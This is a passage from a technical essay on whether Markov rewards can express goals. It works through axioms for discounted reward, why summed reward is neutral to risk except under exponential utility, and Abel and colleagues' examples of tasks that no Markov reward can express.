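If the goal belongs to the agent, the histories consist of the agent's own observations and actions. If it belongs to a designer, the histories consist of what the designer observes, and the designer sends the agent a number. Bowling and colleagues have the designer apply the discounts before sending the reward, so the agent only has to add up what it receives, though the designer could also send the reward and the discount separately. For example, if the first two steps have discounts of 0.5 and 0.8, the designer sends a reward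 of 10 at the third step as 4. The underlying reward is Markov, but the designer needs to remember the product of the discounts so far.

### Temporal γ-Indifference

The fifth axiom relies on the fact that preferences between lotteries can express how much better one thing is than another. If someone is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so A is better than B by as much as C is better than D. With different odds, we can express that one difference is some multiple of the other. Bowling and colleagues use this to require that a step t multiply the difference between any two continuations by a factor γ(t), which must lie between 0 and 1. They call the axiom Temporal γ-Indifference. For every step t, let p = 1/(1 + γ(t)). The axiom requires that, for all lotteries A and B over histories,

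p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A

Let A be a concert, B a dull meeting and t an hour's wait. If γ(t) = 1, every probability in the formula is one half. A coin toss decides whether you go to the concert or the meeting, and the axiom requires you to be indifferent about which of the two would come after an hour's wait.

If you would rather delay the meeting than the concert, your γ(t) is below 1. If γ(t) = 0.5, you must be indifferent between two lotteries. The first gives a two-thirds chance of waiting for the concert and a one-third chance of going straight into the meeting. The second gives a two-thirds chance of waiting for the meeting and a one-third chance of going straight to the concert. For example, if the concert is worth 10, the meeting 2 and the wait −1, both lotteries are worth 10/3.

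It is often easy to find a γ(t) that fits a single pair of continuations, but the axiom requires the same number to work for every pair. If an hour's wait halves the difference between the concert and the meeting but doesn't change the difference between a dinner and a snack, your preferences violate the axiom.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies this axiom and the other four if and only if there are rewards r(t) and discounts γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that

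u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h, where the expected value of u ranks all lotteries as the preference does. For a history of three steps, the formula gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), a discounted sum of Markov rewards. The rewards are unique except for their scale. We can't add a constant to all of them, as we can with utilities, because this would change how histories of different lengths compare.

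The proof is short. The first four axioms provide a utility function, and since its zero point is arbitrary, we can set u(ε) = 0 for the empty history ε. Let r(t) = u(t), the utility of a history that contains only the step t. Then apply the fifth axiom with A = h and B = ε, where p is again 1/(1 + γ(t)):

p(t·h) + (1 − p)ε ~ pt + (1 − p)h

The two lotteries must have the same expected utility. Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

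u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Since u(ε) = 0 and u(t) = r(t), this is the formula in the theorem.

For the other direction, suppose the formula holds. Then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every history h. For any two histories h₁ and h₂, it follows that

u(t·h₁) + γ(t)u(h₂) = u(t·h₂) + γ(t)u(h₁)

Dividing by 1 + γ(t) gives the indifference that the axiom requires, and averaging extends it from single histories to lotteries.

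The proof compares a step followed by a history with the same step followed by nothing, so a person needs preferences about stopping at any point, including points where nobody would stop. For example, a surgeon would have to rank an incision with nothing after it against completed operations.

### Recovering rewards and discounts from choices

If someone satisfies the five axioms, we can work out their rewards and discounts by asking them to choose between lotteries. Applying the formula to a step that happens twice gives u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t). If r(t) is not 0, then

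γ(t) = u(t·t)/r(t) − 1

It is therefore enough to ask the person about single steps, repeated steps and the empty history. Bowling and colleagues' algorithm first sorts these outcomes from worst to best. For each outcome, it then searches for a gamble between the best and the worst that the person considers equally good. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble, minus the chance of the best outcome in the empty history's gamble.

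Here is an invented example with two kinds of step, a day at the beach and a day of filling in tax forms.

| Outcome | Chance of the best outcome in an equally good gamble | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Two beach days | 1 | 0.6 |
| One beach day | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0 |
| One day of tax forms | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Two days of tax forms | 0 | −0.4 |

A beach day has a reward of 0.4 and a discount of 0.6/0.4 − 1, or 0.5, so it halves the value of whatever follows it. A day of tax forms has a reward of −0.2 and a discount of 1, so it leaves that value unchanged.

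We can also use these numbers to predict how this person ranks mixed sequences. A beach day followed by tax forms should be worth 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3, and the reverse order −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2. The person should therefore consider the first sequence exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of two beach days and a 0.3 chance of two days of tax forms. If they give a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.7, their preferences violate the axiom, and the recovered numbers don't represent them. The algorithm assumes the axioms hold, so anyone who uses it with real people should include checks like this.

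If r(t) is 0, the repeated step is also worth 0, so we can't use it to find the discount. We can instead use the utility of t followed by some history h whose own utility is not 0, because then γ(t) = u(t·h)/u(h).

Small errors in the answers or in the discount can have large effects. If the person had answered 0.75 instead of 0.8 for one beach day, its discount would have been 0.71 instead of 0.5. Pitis points out that raising a constant discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of an endless stream of equal rewards by more than 10%. The discount also depends on the length of a step, for the same reason that annual interest rates are higher than monthly ones.

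Some research skips this problem by assuming that a reward exists. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) takes this as an axiom so it can focus on how preferences between parts of trajectories relate to preferences between infinite ones. The simplification is reasonable, but it assumes everything that the more basic axioms require.

### How the conditions are related

The three papers arrive at the same formula with different limits on the multiplier.

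| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility | Multiplier on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(τ) | Any positive number, may vary |
| Temporal γ-Indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h) | From 0 to 1, may vary |
| Temporal γ-Indifference with a single γ | r(t) + γu(h) | From 0 to 1, constant |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(τ) | 1 |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(end) − φ(start) | 1 |

Pitis's axioms also allow any positive multiplier, provided the requirement about the distant future is met. Bowling and colleagues prove that their axiom is equivalent to additivity when γ(t) is always 1, and to memorylessness when γ(t) can be any positive number.

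A multiplier of 0 needs separate treatment. Once a chess game is over, a player may not care what happens next, even if they would otherwise prefer some continuations to others. The original memorylessness axiom doesn't allow this. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) revises the axiom so that each event must either preserve the ranking of what follows or make all continuations equally good. The paper also states the version of Temporal γ-Indifference with a single γ, which leads to the usual constant discount.

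The original cliff example fits a varying discount between 0 and 1, but the version in which the agent trips has a multiplier of 1.2. The walker who cares twice as much about lunch after taking the road also has a multiplier above 1, and that preference is consistent. The upper limit of 1 has more to do with reinforcement learning practice than with rationality. For example, Pitis notes that an existing analysis of whether standard algorithms converge with a varying discount covers only discounts up to 1.

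A designer who chooses a Markov reward imposes all five axioms on the goal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues urge designers to ask whether this is appropriate.

The fifth axiom requires the agent to rank future lotteries the same way no matter how much reward it has already collected. In the game with two coin flips, someone who plays safe after getting 0 but gambles after getting 10 violates this axiom, unless the state records the first result.

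## Why summed reward is neutral to risk, and the exponential exception

With a constant discount, no choice of Markov rewards can express risk aversion about a total. If the discount can vary from one kind of step to another, rewards can express exactly one family of risk-averse preferences, those with exponential utility functions.

### The utility of a total

Let x be the amount of something the agent collects in one step, such as points, pounds or soda cans, and let X be the total for the whole run. The owner ranks lotteries by the expected value of U(X), where U increases with X. If U is concave, the owner is risk-averse in the total. As before, we set U(0) = 0. The designer can choose any Markov reward r(x), not just x itself, as long as its expected sum ranks all lotteries as the owner does.

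Suppose there is no discount. Since utility is unique up to scale and shift, and a run with no steps has both a return and a utility of 0, we can choose the units of reward so that the return of every run equals U(X). If the first step brings in x and the rest of the run brings in y,

U(x + y) = r(x) + U(y)

for all x and y. Setting y = 0 gives r(x) = U(x), and therefore

U(x + y) = U(x) + U(y)

Value must be proportional to total points, so twenty points are worth exactly twice as much as ten. This makes value a straight-line function of the total, so the owner has to be risk-neutral in it.

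If the market stall owner's utility is the square root of total takings, which is a concave function, the first £100 is worth 10 and a second £100 adds only 4.1. The reward for a £100 day would have to be 10 on the first day and 4.1 on the second, but a reward that depends only on the day's takings is the same on both.

A constant discount leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the owner cares about a discounted total x + βY, where Y is the discounted total for the rest of the run. The designer can give the rewards a constant discount γ, which may differ from β. The rewards must then satisfy

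U(x + βY) = r(x) + γU(Y)

Setting Y = 0 again gives r(x) = U(x). Setting x = 0 gives U(βY) = γU(Y). Substituting both into the equation, we get

U(x + βY) = U(x) + U(βY)

This is the earlier equation with βY in place of y, so U is a straight line and γ must equal β. So if the owner cares about the undiscounted total (β = 1), discounting the rewards will not make the agent averse to risk in that total.

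### A test with two steps

The choice between the market stall's two plans is a general test of risk aversion about a total. In the simplest version, a single fair coin flip decides the amounts for two steps.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 1, then 1 | 0, then 0 | 2 or 0 |
| Alternating | 1, then 0 | 0, then 1 | Always 1 |

In both lotteries, each step brings in 1 with probability one half, and the average total is 1. Someone who is risk-averse in the total prefers the alternating lottery. But with Markov rewards and a constant discount, both have an expected return of

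½(1 + γ)(r(1) + r(0))

The agent is indifferent between the two lotteries for any values of r(1) and r(0), so making the reward more concave does not create a preference. Using a different reward function for each step would not create one either, because each step has the same distribution of amounts in both lotteries.

Kochov (2015), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, explains this indifference with a similar choice between two assets. A person owns an asset that will pay more this period if some event occurs. They can add an asset that will pay more next period if the same event occurs, or one that will pay more next period if it doesn't. The second option makes their overall fortune less uncertain but makes their consumption vary more from one period to the next. In the standard discounted utility model, the curvature of one function determines how much the person dislikes each kind of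 variation, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Harvey's *Utility Functions for Infinite-Period Planning* (1986) describes the same test for public policies with long-term effects. Someone may prefer the alternating lottery because it rules out the catastrophe of two bad periods. Harvey separates this attitude from a dislike of unequal periods by writing utility as f(V), where V is a weighted sum of a function v of each period's amount. The function v determines how much the person would give up in one period to gain in another, and f determines their attitude to risk across periods. Someone indifferent in every such test has a linear f. The market stall's square-root reward changes v but leaves f linear.

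If the discount depends on what happened in the step, the two lotteries can differ in value. Multiplying out the returns, the matched lottery's expected utility minus the alternating lottery's is

½(γ(1) − γ(0))(r(1) − r(0))

If r(1) is larger than r(0), the agent prefers the alternating lottery only if γ(1) is smaller than γ(0), meaning that a success makes the agent care less about the next step than a failure does. The rewards affect how strongly the agent prefers this lottery, but if the discounts are equal, the agent is not risk-averse about the total.

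### The exponential exception

With a discount that depends on the step, the condition on U becomes

U(x + y) = r(x) + γ(x)U(y)

For any positive λ, the following utility function satisfies it:

U(X) = (1 − e^(−λX))/λ

To see this, note that e^(−λ(x+y)) is the product of e^(−λx) and e^(−λy). It follows that

U(x + y) = (1 − e^(−λx))/λ + e^(−λx)U(y)

The reward is therefore r(x) = (1 − e^(−λx))/λ and the discount is γ(x) = e^(−λx). Both depend only on the amount collected in the latest step. A larger λ means stronger risk aversion, and as λ approaches 0, the utility function approaches the straight line U(X) = X.

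For λ = 0.1, the rewards and discounts for three amounts are:

| Points in the step | Reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.30 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 6.32 | 0.37 |

If the agent collects 10 points twice, it receives a reward of 6.32 each time, but the discount from the first step multiplies the second reward by 0.37, reducing its value to 2.33. The total, 8.65, equals U(20).

One way to understand the exception is to imagine an owner who needs an unknown number of points, and that this target has an exponential distribution with an average of 1/λ. The probability that X points are enough is then 1 − e^(−λX), which is U(X) apart from the scale. With an exponential distribution, if 10 points turn out not to be enough, the number still needed has the same distribution as the original target, so the agent can forget the points it already has. If the target were known to be 15, an agent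 with 10 points would have to remember them, because it would need only 5 more.

The discount e^(−λx) is between 0 and 1 when x is not negative, but it exceeds 1 at any step that loses points. For example, with λ = 0.1, losing 5 points multiplies the value of the future by 1.65. The memorylessness axiom of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allows such a multiplier, but the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues doesn't. This matters for an agent that has to minimise losses, because x is negative at every step with a loss. If all runs have the same length, the designer can avoid the problem by adding a constant to x at every step, since raising every total by the same amount doesn't change how an exponential utility ranks lotteries. If the lengths differ, the constant would favour longer runs.

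If a run never ends and the agent keeps earning points, U approaches 1/λ whatever the agent does, so the limit can't distinguish between policies. Comparing them after each finite number of steps still can.

### Why no other utility function works

Suppose that some increasing U satisfies the condition with a discount that depends on the step. As before, setting y = 0 gives r(x) = U(x). The order of the two amounts makes no difference to their total, so

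U(x) + γ(x)U(y) = U(y) + γ(y)U(x)

Rearranging, we get

(1 − γ(x))/U(x) = (1 − γ(y))/U(y)

for all x and y other than 0. The ratio must therefore be the same number for every amount. Call it k, so that γ(x) = 1 − kU(x).

If k is 0, every discount is 1, and we already know that U is a straight line. If k is not 0, substituting for γ(x) gives

1 − kU(x + y) = (1 − kU(x))(1 − kU(y))

Therefore γ(x + y) = γ(x)γ(y). For example, the discount for collecting 20 points at once must equal the combined discount for collecting 10 points twice. The only monotonic functions that turn sums into products are exponentials, so γ(x) = e^(−λx) for some λ, and U is the exponential utility function up to scale. The agent is risk-averse if λ is positive and risk-seeking if λ is negative, in which case the discount exceeds 1 whenever x is positive.

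The argument also holds if x can only be a whole number of points. The discount for n points is then the discount for one point raised to the power n, which is again exponential.

Someone with exponential utility makes the same choice between two gambles however much they already have. This is a strong restriction, since many people would take a given bet if they were rich but refuse it if they were poor.

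### The game with two coin flips

In the game described at the beginning, the agent receives 0 or 10 points by chance and then chooses between a sure 4 points and a coin flip for 0 or 10. The next table gives the expected utility of each choice under square-root utility and under exponential utility with λ = 0.1. The exponential figures omit the division by λ, which does not affect the choice.

| First result | Square root: safe | Square root: gamble | Exponential: safe | Exponential: gamble |
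|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 0.330 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 3.74 | 3.82 | 0.753 | 0.748 |

An owner with square-root utility wants the agent to play safe after a 0 and gamble after a 10. No Markov reward can make this mixed policy uniquely best, because the policy depends on the first result.

This is an instance of a general result in the supplement to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A set of policies is exactly the set of best policies for some Markov reward if and only if we can describe it by listing the permitted actions in each state. Such a set also contains every policy that mixes permitted actions. For example, no Markov reward expresses "always go in the same direction" in this sense, because an agent that sometimes goes left and sometimes right would score as well as one that keeps to a single direction.

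An owner with exponential utility wants the agent to play safe both times. Playing safe is better by only 0.005 after a 10, compared with 0.014 after a 0, because the first 10 points reduce the value of everything that follows to 37% of what it would be after a 0. But it is still better in both cases. At λ = 0.05 the owner would want the agent to gamble both times, and the preference switches at about λ = 0.082. No λ makes the mixed policy the only best one.

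A constant discount is enough here if the designer needs only the best policy, since a larger reward for the safe action will make the agent play safe both times. But it can't reproduce the owner's whole ranking. With any Markov reward and a constant discount, the mixed policy has the same expected return as its opposite, which gambles after a 0 and plays safe after a 10, because each uses the safe option half of the time. With exponential utility at λ = 0.1, the mixed policy is worth 5.39 and its opposite 5.35, so the owner prefers the mixed policy.

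### A theorem about individual trajectories

The derivation for constant discounts assumes that the reward ranks all lotteries as the owner does. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate need only the ranking of individual trajectories. They fix a set of states, a set of actions and a discount γ of at least 0.5. Let R₁ and R₂ be two Markov rewards, and let G₁ and G₂ be their returns, both calculated with this γ. If G₁ and G₂ rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, there are a number a and a positive number b such that

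G₁ = bG₂ + a

for every such sequence.

To apply this to risk, suppose a designer has a reward R₁ and wants a second reward R₂ whose return equals U(G₁) for some increasing concave U. Because U is increasing, R₁ and R₂ rank all trajectories in the same order. By the theorem, U must then be a straight line over the returns that can occur. Skalse and Abate conclude that no Markov reward can express the exponential, logarithmic, power or quadratic utility of a return, except in the trivial case where the original reward doesn't distinguish between policies.

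The proof considers the total discounted weight a trajectory gives to each state-action pair. With γ = 0.5, the steps have weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on. If a trajectory contains only two pairs, we can give the first any total weight from 0 to 2 by choosing the steps at which it occurs, just as we can write any number in binary. With γ = 0.4, no total between 0.67 and 1 is possible, because the pair's weight is at least 1 if it occurs at the first step and at most 0.67 if it doesn't. When there are no such gaps, enough trajectories have equal return under R₁ that these equalities determine R₂ up to scale and shift.

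Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs a lower limit on γ. A small example shows that it does. Suppose one state has three actions, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the discount is 0.1. The first step at which two trajectories differ always decides which has the higher return, because the rewards at that step differ by at least 1, while all later rewards, discounted back to that step, can change the difference by at most about 0.22. Lowering the largest reward from 2 to 1.9 leaves the order of all trajectories the same. But it changes the returns from repeating each action forever from 0, 1.11 and 2.22 to 0, 1.11 and 2.11, and the new returns are not a straight-line function of the old ones.

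With such a heavy discount, most of the return comes from a single step, so a concave reward for each step can resemble risk aversion in the return. This gap in the theorem matters little in practice, since designers typically choose a discount of at least 0.9. The gap also doesn't make the exponential utility of a discounted return expressible.

In the theorem, the second reward must use the same discount as the first. A different constant would not help if the reward has to rank all lotteries correctly, as the derivation above shows. The theorem does not cover discounts that depend on the step, so it is compatible with the exponential exception. The exception also concerns an undiscounted total of points rather than the discounted return in the theorem.

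The phrase "all infinite sequences" also matters because it includes sequences that could never occur in a particular environment. If the environment branches like a tree and the agent never returns to an earlier state, each final state identifies the whole path that led to it, so a designer can choose rewards that produce any utility of the return. Skalse and Abate object that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the same reward would not work in another one. Their objection is a good reason to consider all sequences if the agent has to learn in an unfamiliar environment. It is less persuasive in a small, known game like the one with two coin flips, because the designer could easily have the state record the first result.

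### Earlier results in economics and operations research

Researchers in other fields knew much of this before the debate about the reward hypothesis began. In 1972 Ronald Howard and James Matheson studied Markov decision processes in which the agent maximizes the expected exponential utility of its total reward. Exponential utility was convenient because the reward already collected doesn't affect the choice between future gambles, so the agent doesn't have to keep track of it.

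Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, defined a kind of risk aversion that arises only when an outcome has more than one attribute. The attributes could be health and income, or income in two different years. A person with this attitude prefers a gamble that always gives them one good thing and one bad thing to a gamble that gives them both good things or both bad things. Under certain assumptions about behaviour, utility has one of three forms, and Richard showed that only the "negative multiplicative form" has this property. For two attributes we can write it as

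u(x) + v(y) − k·u(x)v(y)

with a positive k. The last term reduces the value of having both good things. Without it, the utility is a plain sum, and the person is indifferent. Exponential utility of a total is a special case in which u and v are the same function and k is λ.

In 1983, Larry Epstein connected this attitude to discounting. He assumed expected utility and stationarity, which means that delaying two plans by one period and putting the same consumption before each doesn't change their ranking. Stationarity is close to memorylessness and leads to the same kind of formula, with a discount that may depend on consumption. Kochov points out that without uncertainty, stationarity allows a much wider range of preferences. The restriction comes from applying it to plans with uncertain results, because adding a period at the beginning must then preserve averages.

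Epstein also noticed that if the discount falls as consumption rises, people will want a good period to follow a bad one, as in the alternating lottery. Economists often make this assumption because it helps ensure that a model of the economy has a single, stable long-run state, so they may assume risk aversion across periods without intending to.

Other economists call the attitude correlation aversion. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Stanca, 2023) describes it as aversion to risks that persist through time, and finds that it is the main driver of results in many models of asset prices, climate policy and taxation. These models use recursive preferences, under which the value of a plan depends on current consumption and the value of what follows, but the latter need not be a plain expectation. A designer who chooses a constant discount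 rules out correlation aversion.

The operations researcher Matthew Sobel asked what the usual reasons for discounting imply about risk. Sobel first derived discounting from four axioms on preferences between uncertain streams of payoffs. If a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function also represented those preferences, it had to be risk-neutral. Later, Sobel (2024) showed that this neutrality depends on the converse of one axiom, called decomposition. Without that converse, the four axioms allow utility to be a nonlinear function of a discounted value.

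The later result is consistent with the derivation above. Discounting future points doesn't make it irrational for a person to be risk-averse about the discounted total. Risk neutrality comes from also requiring utility to be a sum of rewards that each depend only on their own step.

### Exponential utility of a discounted return

The exponential exception disappears if the owner discounts the points themselves. Suppose the owner cares about U(x + βY) for some β below 1, and the designer may again use a discount γ(x) that depends on the step:

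U(x + βY) = r(x) + γ(x)U(Y)

As before, the equation requires U to be linear or exponential. Setting x = 0 also gives U(βY) = γ(0)U(Y), so the ratio of U(βY) to U(Y) must be the same for every Y. With exponential utility, the ratio is close to β for small totals and close to 1 for large ones, so U must be linear.

The economics paper *Once Upon a Time Preference* reaches a related conclusion by extending the standard discounted model to include aversion to risk itself, as well as the wish for smooth consumption. The extended model rules out preferring benefits merely because they come earlier, unless we give up some of the rationality conditions. Here too, an owner who wants a Markov reward has to choose between discounting the points and being risk-averse about their total.

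An agent can still maximize the expected exponential utility of a discounted return if we let it use something other than a Markov reward. Its best policy then generally changes over time. To see why, write the return as x + βY and multiply by the risk aversion λ:

λ(x + βY) = λx + (λβ)Y

After the first step, the agent should evaluate the remaining return Y with a risk aversion of λβ. After n steps, its risk aversion should be λβⁿ. The agent becomes steadily less averse to risk in the remaining return, even if its situation is the same at every step.

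Suppose an agent chooses between a sure 4 points and a coin flip for 0 or 10 at every step, forever, with β = 0.9 and λ = 0.1. The coin flips are independent, so the agent can consider each step separately. Its risk aversion is 0.1 at the first step, 0.09 at the second and 0.081 at the third. It should take the sure points only when its risk aversion is above about 0.082, so the best policy is to take them twice and then gamble forever. With β = 0.99, it should take the sure points for 20 steps before gambling. No policy that depends only on the state can do this, because the state never changes.

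The change is less strange given that a gamble at the fiftieth step has little effect on the discounted total, and people with smooth utility functions are almost neutral to small risks. But the agent must keep judging gambles from its original point of view. If it started afresh at each step with λ = 0.1, it would always plan to gamble from the third step onwards but never do so.

Research on the exponential utility of discounted reward over an infinite horizon goes back to papers by Jaquette from 1973 and 1976, which Bäuerle and Rieder cite. *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) proves that, for any discount below 1 and any level of risk aversion, an environment with finitely many states and actions has a best policy that stops changing after a fixed number of steps and from then on depends only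 on the state. Earlier work had stated this result, but Bäuerle and colleagues found parts of the proof difficult to verify and supplied a new one.

They first show that, for each discount, there is a range of risk aversion near zero throughout which the same policy is best, and that this policy depends only on the state. Because the range includes zero, this policy is also best for a risk-neutral agent. Since λβⁿ shrinks towards zero, it enters the range after enough steps and stays there. In the example, λβⁿ enters the range at the third step, and from then on the agent gambles, as a risk-neutral agent would.

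An owner who chooses this objective to get a cautious agent may therefore get one that is cautious only at first. To follow the best policy, the agent must track how many steps have passed, but not how many points it has collected. Most other utility functions require it to track both. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* shows that such problems can be solved as ordinary Markov decision processes with an extended state.

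## Goals that need memory, and rewards that remember

To follow the mixed policy in the game with two coin flips, an agent has to remember the first result. Many goals that have nothing to do with risk also depend on the past, and in 2021 Abel and colleagues proved that Markov rewards cannot express some of them. Rewards that also depend on the past can express many risk-averse goals, but the agent then has a larger state to learn about.

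### Alice, Bob and three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to carry out a task. Alice first decides on the task, then looks for a reward that will lead Bob to do it. She may know much more about the environment than Bob, but the reward is all she can send him.

Abel and colleagues think that defining a task by a goal or a single best policy leaves out too much. Their example is a standard textbook environment in which a robot moves around a small grid with a wall, a goal and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, walking into the fire and standing still forever both count as failures, though Alice presumably minds the fire more. Abel and colleagues therefore consider three more expressive kinds of task.

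| Kind of task | What Alice specifies | What the reward must do |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | Which policies are good enough | Give all of them the highest expected return, and every other policy less |
| Ordering of policies | Which policies are better than which | Put their expected returns in the same order |
| Ordering of trajectories | Which runs of a fixed length are better than which | Put their returns in the same order |

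The orderings can be partial, so Alice may leave some pairs unranked. An ordering of trajectories can express fairly detailed wishes, such as that the robot should reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, if it can't, reach a halfway point within twenty. The policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state, and the discount is a fixed part of the environment.

Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind of task, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. In a plain-language summary, they give the example of a robot that should go all the way around a block, clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position on the grid does not record that.

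### An unreachable state and a varied menu

Abel and colleagues also give two smaller examples, each with two states and two actions. The examples are abstract, so the stories here are invented.

Suppose a guard robot starts at a gate and can either stay there or walk to a yard. Alice accepts only one policy: stay at the gate, and walk back if ever in the yard. A second policy also stays at the gate, but would remain in the yard if ever there. The robot never leaves the gate under either policy, so it receives the same rewards, and no reward can make one policy better than the other. A reward that depends on the robot's history would not help, because both policies produce the same history.

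Bowling and colleagues point out that this task breaks one of their assumptions rather than an axiom. They assume that a preference between policies depends only on the lotteries over histories they produce, and these two policies produce the same lottery. Alice may still have a good reason for her preference, since someone might push the robot into the yard. Once she includes that possibility in the environment, the policies produce different histories and a Markov reward can distinguish them.

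The other example is harder to dismiss. A cook serves lunch and then dinner, and each meal can be fish or meat. Alice wants the two meals to differ and doesn't mind which comes first. Let fish and meat earn rewards of f₁ and m₁ at lunch and f₂ and m₂ at dinner.

| Menu | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Fish, then meat | f₁ + m₂ | Yes |
| Meat, then fish | m₁ + f₂ | Yes |
| Fish, then fish | f₁ + f₂ | No |
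| Meat, then meat | m₁ + m₂ | No |

The returns of the two acceptable menus add up to f₁ + m₁ + f₂ + m₂, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable menus therefore can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. A discount multiplies f₂ and m₂ by the same factor, so the two totals remain equal. Abel and colleagues note that the task remains inexpressible even if Alice can choose the discount or change how the environment moves from state to state.

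Bowling and colleagues show that this task violates their fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. After a fish lunch Alice prefers meat for dinner, and after a meat lunch she prefers fish. The axiom requires each lunch to multiply the difference in value between the two dinners by a factor between 0 and 1, so lunch can weaken or remove a preference between dinners but can't reverse it.

In the game with two coin flips, the owner with square-root utility prefers the safe option after a 0 and the gamble after a 10, so the first result reverses the ranking of the two options. Risk aversion that changes with wealth is therefore inexpressible for the same reason as Alice's wish for a varied menu.

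### Finding a reward, or showing that there is none

Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that find a Markov reward for a given task in a given environment, or show that none exists. The algorithms use the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards. The weight on each state-action pair is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later occasions scaled down by the discount. These weights don't depend on the rewards, so Alice can calculate them first and treat the rewards as unknowns. Each of her requirements is then a linear equation or inequality.

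Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm requires them all to have the same expected return and certain other policies to have a return at least ε lower. It then uses linear programming to make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above 0, the solution is a reward that expresses the task; otherwise, no Markov reward does. Alice must limit the rewards to a range such as −1 to 1, because otherwise she could increase ε just by multiplying every reward by ten.

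The algorithm only has to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbours, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each has only 8 that differ from it in one state. Comparing neighbours is enough because a path of single-state changes leads from any policy to an optimal one without ever lowering the return. If the path starts at an acceptable policy, it can't leave the acceptable set, because it would have to pass through a neighbour, and the neighbours are worse. The optimal policy it reaches is therefore acceptable. A path from an unacceptable policy to that optimal policy must enter the set through a neighbour, so the unacceptable policy is no better than that neighbour and worse than every acceptable policy.

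For the cook, the constraints are

f₁ + m₂ = m₁ + f₂

f₁ + f₂ + ε ≤ f₁ + m₂

m₁ + m₂ + ε ≤ f₁ + m₂

The second line requires m₂ ≥ f₂ + ε, and the third requires f₁ ≥ m₁ + ε. Adding these gives f₁ + m₂ ≥ m₁ + f₂ + 2ε. This agrees with the first line only if ε is 0 or less, so the algorithm reports that no such reward exists.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the rewards can be any numbers. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem is NP-hard when Alice can use only a few values, such as 0 and 1, so there is probably no efficient method for that version.

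Alice can also look for one reward that works in several environments by combining their constraints. Sometimes a task has a suitable reward in each environment but none that works in all of them. In the paper's example, the same action keeps the agent where it is in one environment and moves it in the other, so an agent following the acceptable policy settles in a different place in each. A reward that depends only on the state can't favour both places. The example relies on that restriction, because a reward of +1 for each correct action and −1 for each wrong one would work in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they do not give one.

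Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022) suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that the algorithms can also help detect when the state is missing information. If the algorithms find no reward, the state may be leaving out something the task requires. In the cook's case, the state at dinner leaves out what was for lunch.

### Random tasks and a grid world

Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by running the algorithm on randomly generated sets of acceptable policies, with 200 sets for each data point. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They then varied six features, including the number of states, the discount and how random the environment was.

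In nearly every condition, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in a set became more different from one another. The second trend arises because any policy that combines the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal. For example, if two optimal policies differ in all four states and the agent visits all four, there are 16 combinations, but Alice accepts only two.

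More tasks are expressible if the acceptable policies have to beat all the others but need not tie with each other. Suppose Alice eats two meals a day and wants fish at least once. A reward of 1 for fish and 0 for meat gives 2 for fish twice, 1 for fish once and 0 for meat twice, so the three acceptable menus all beat the unacceptable one. The three can't tie for best, because fish and meat would then need the same reward at each meal, and meat twice would tie with them. The drawback is that a cook who maximizes reward will always serve fish twice, although Alice is indifferent between the acceptable menus.

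These results show that inexpressible tasks are not rare in small environments, but they don't show how often a real designer would encounter one. People don't choose policies at random, and Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they used.

Abel and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn from a reward that the algorithm had designed, using the grid with the fire, where the robot slips sideways 35% of the time. Alice accepts two policies, both very cautious: next to the fire, the robot heads in a direction that can't take it into the flames and relies on slipping to make progress. They trained Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, 50 times with the designed reward and 50 times with the usual one, which is +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

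With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. It learned a policy close to these, but not identical to any of them, with the usual reward. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the designed reward had a large advantage, because the algorithm built it from the acceptable policies. They don't conclude that either reward is better, since the two express different goals. But the experiment shows that someone who writes down +1 and −1 without much thought may specify a less cautious robot than they want.

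### A reward equal to the change in utility

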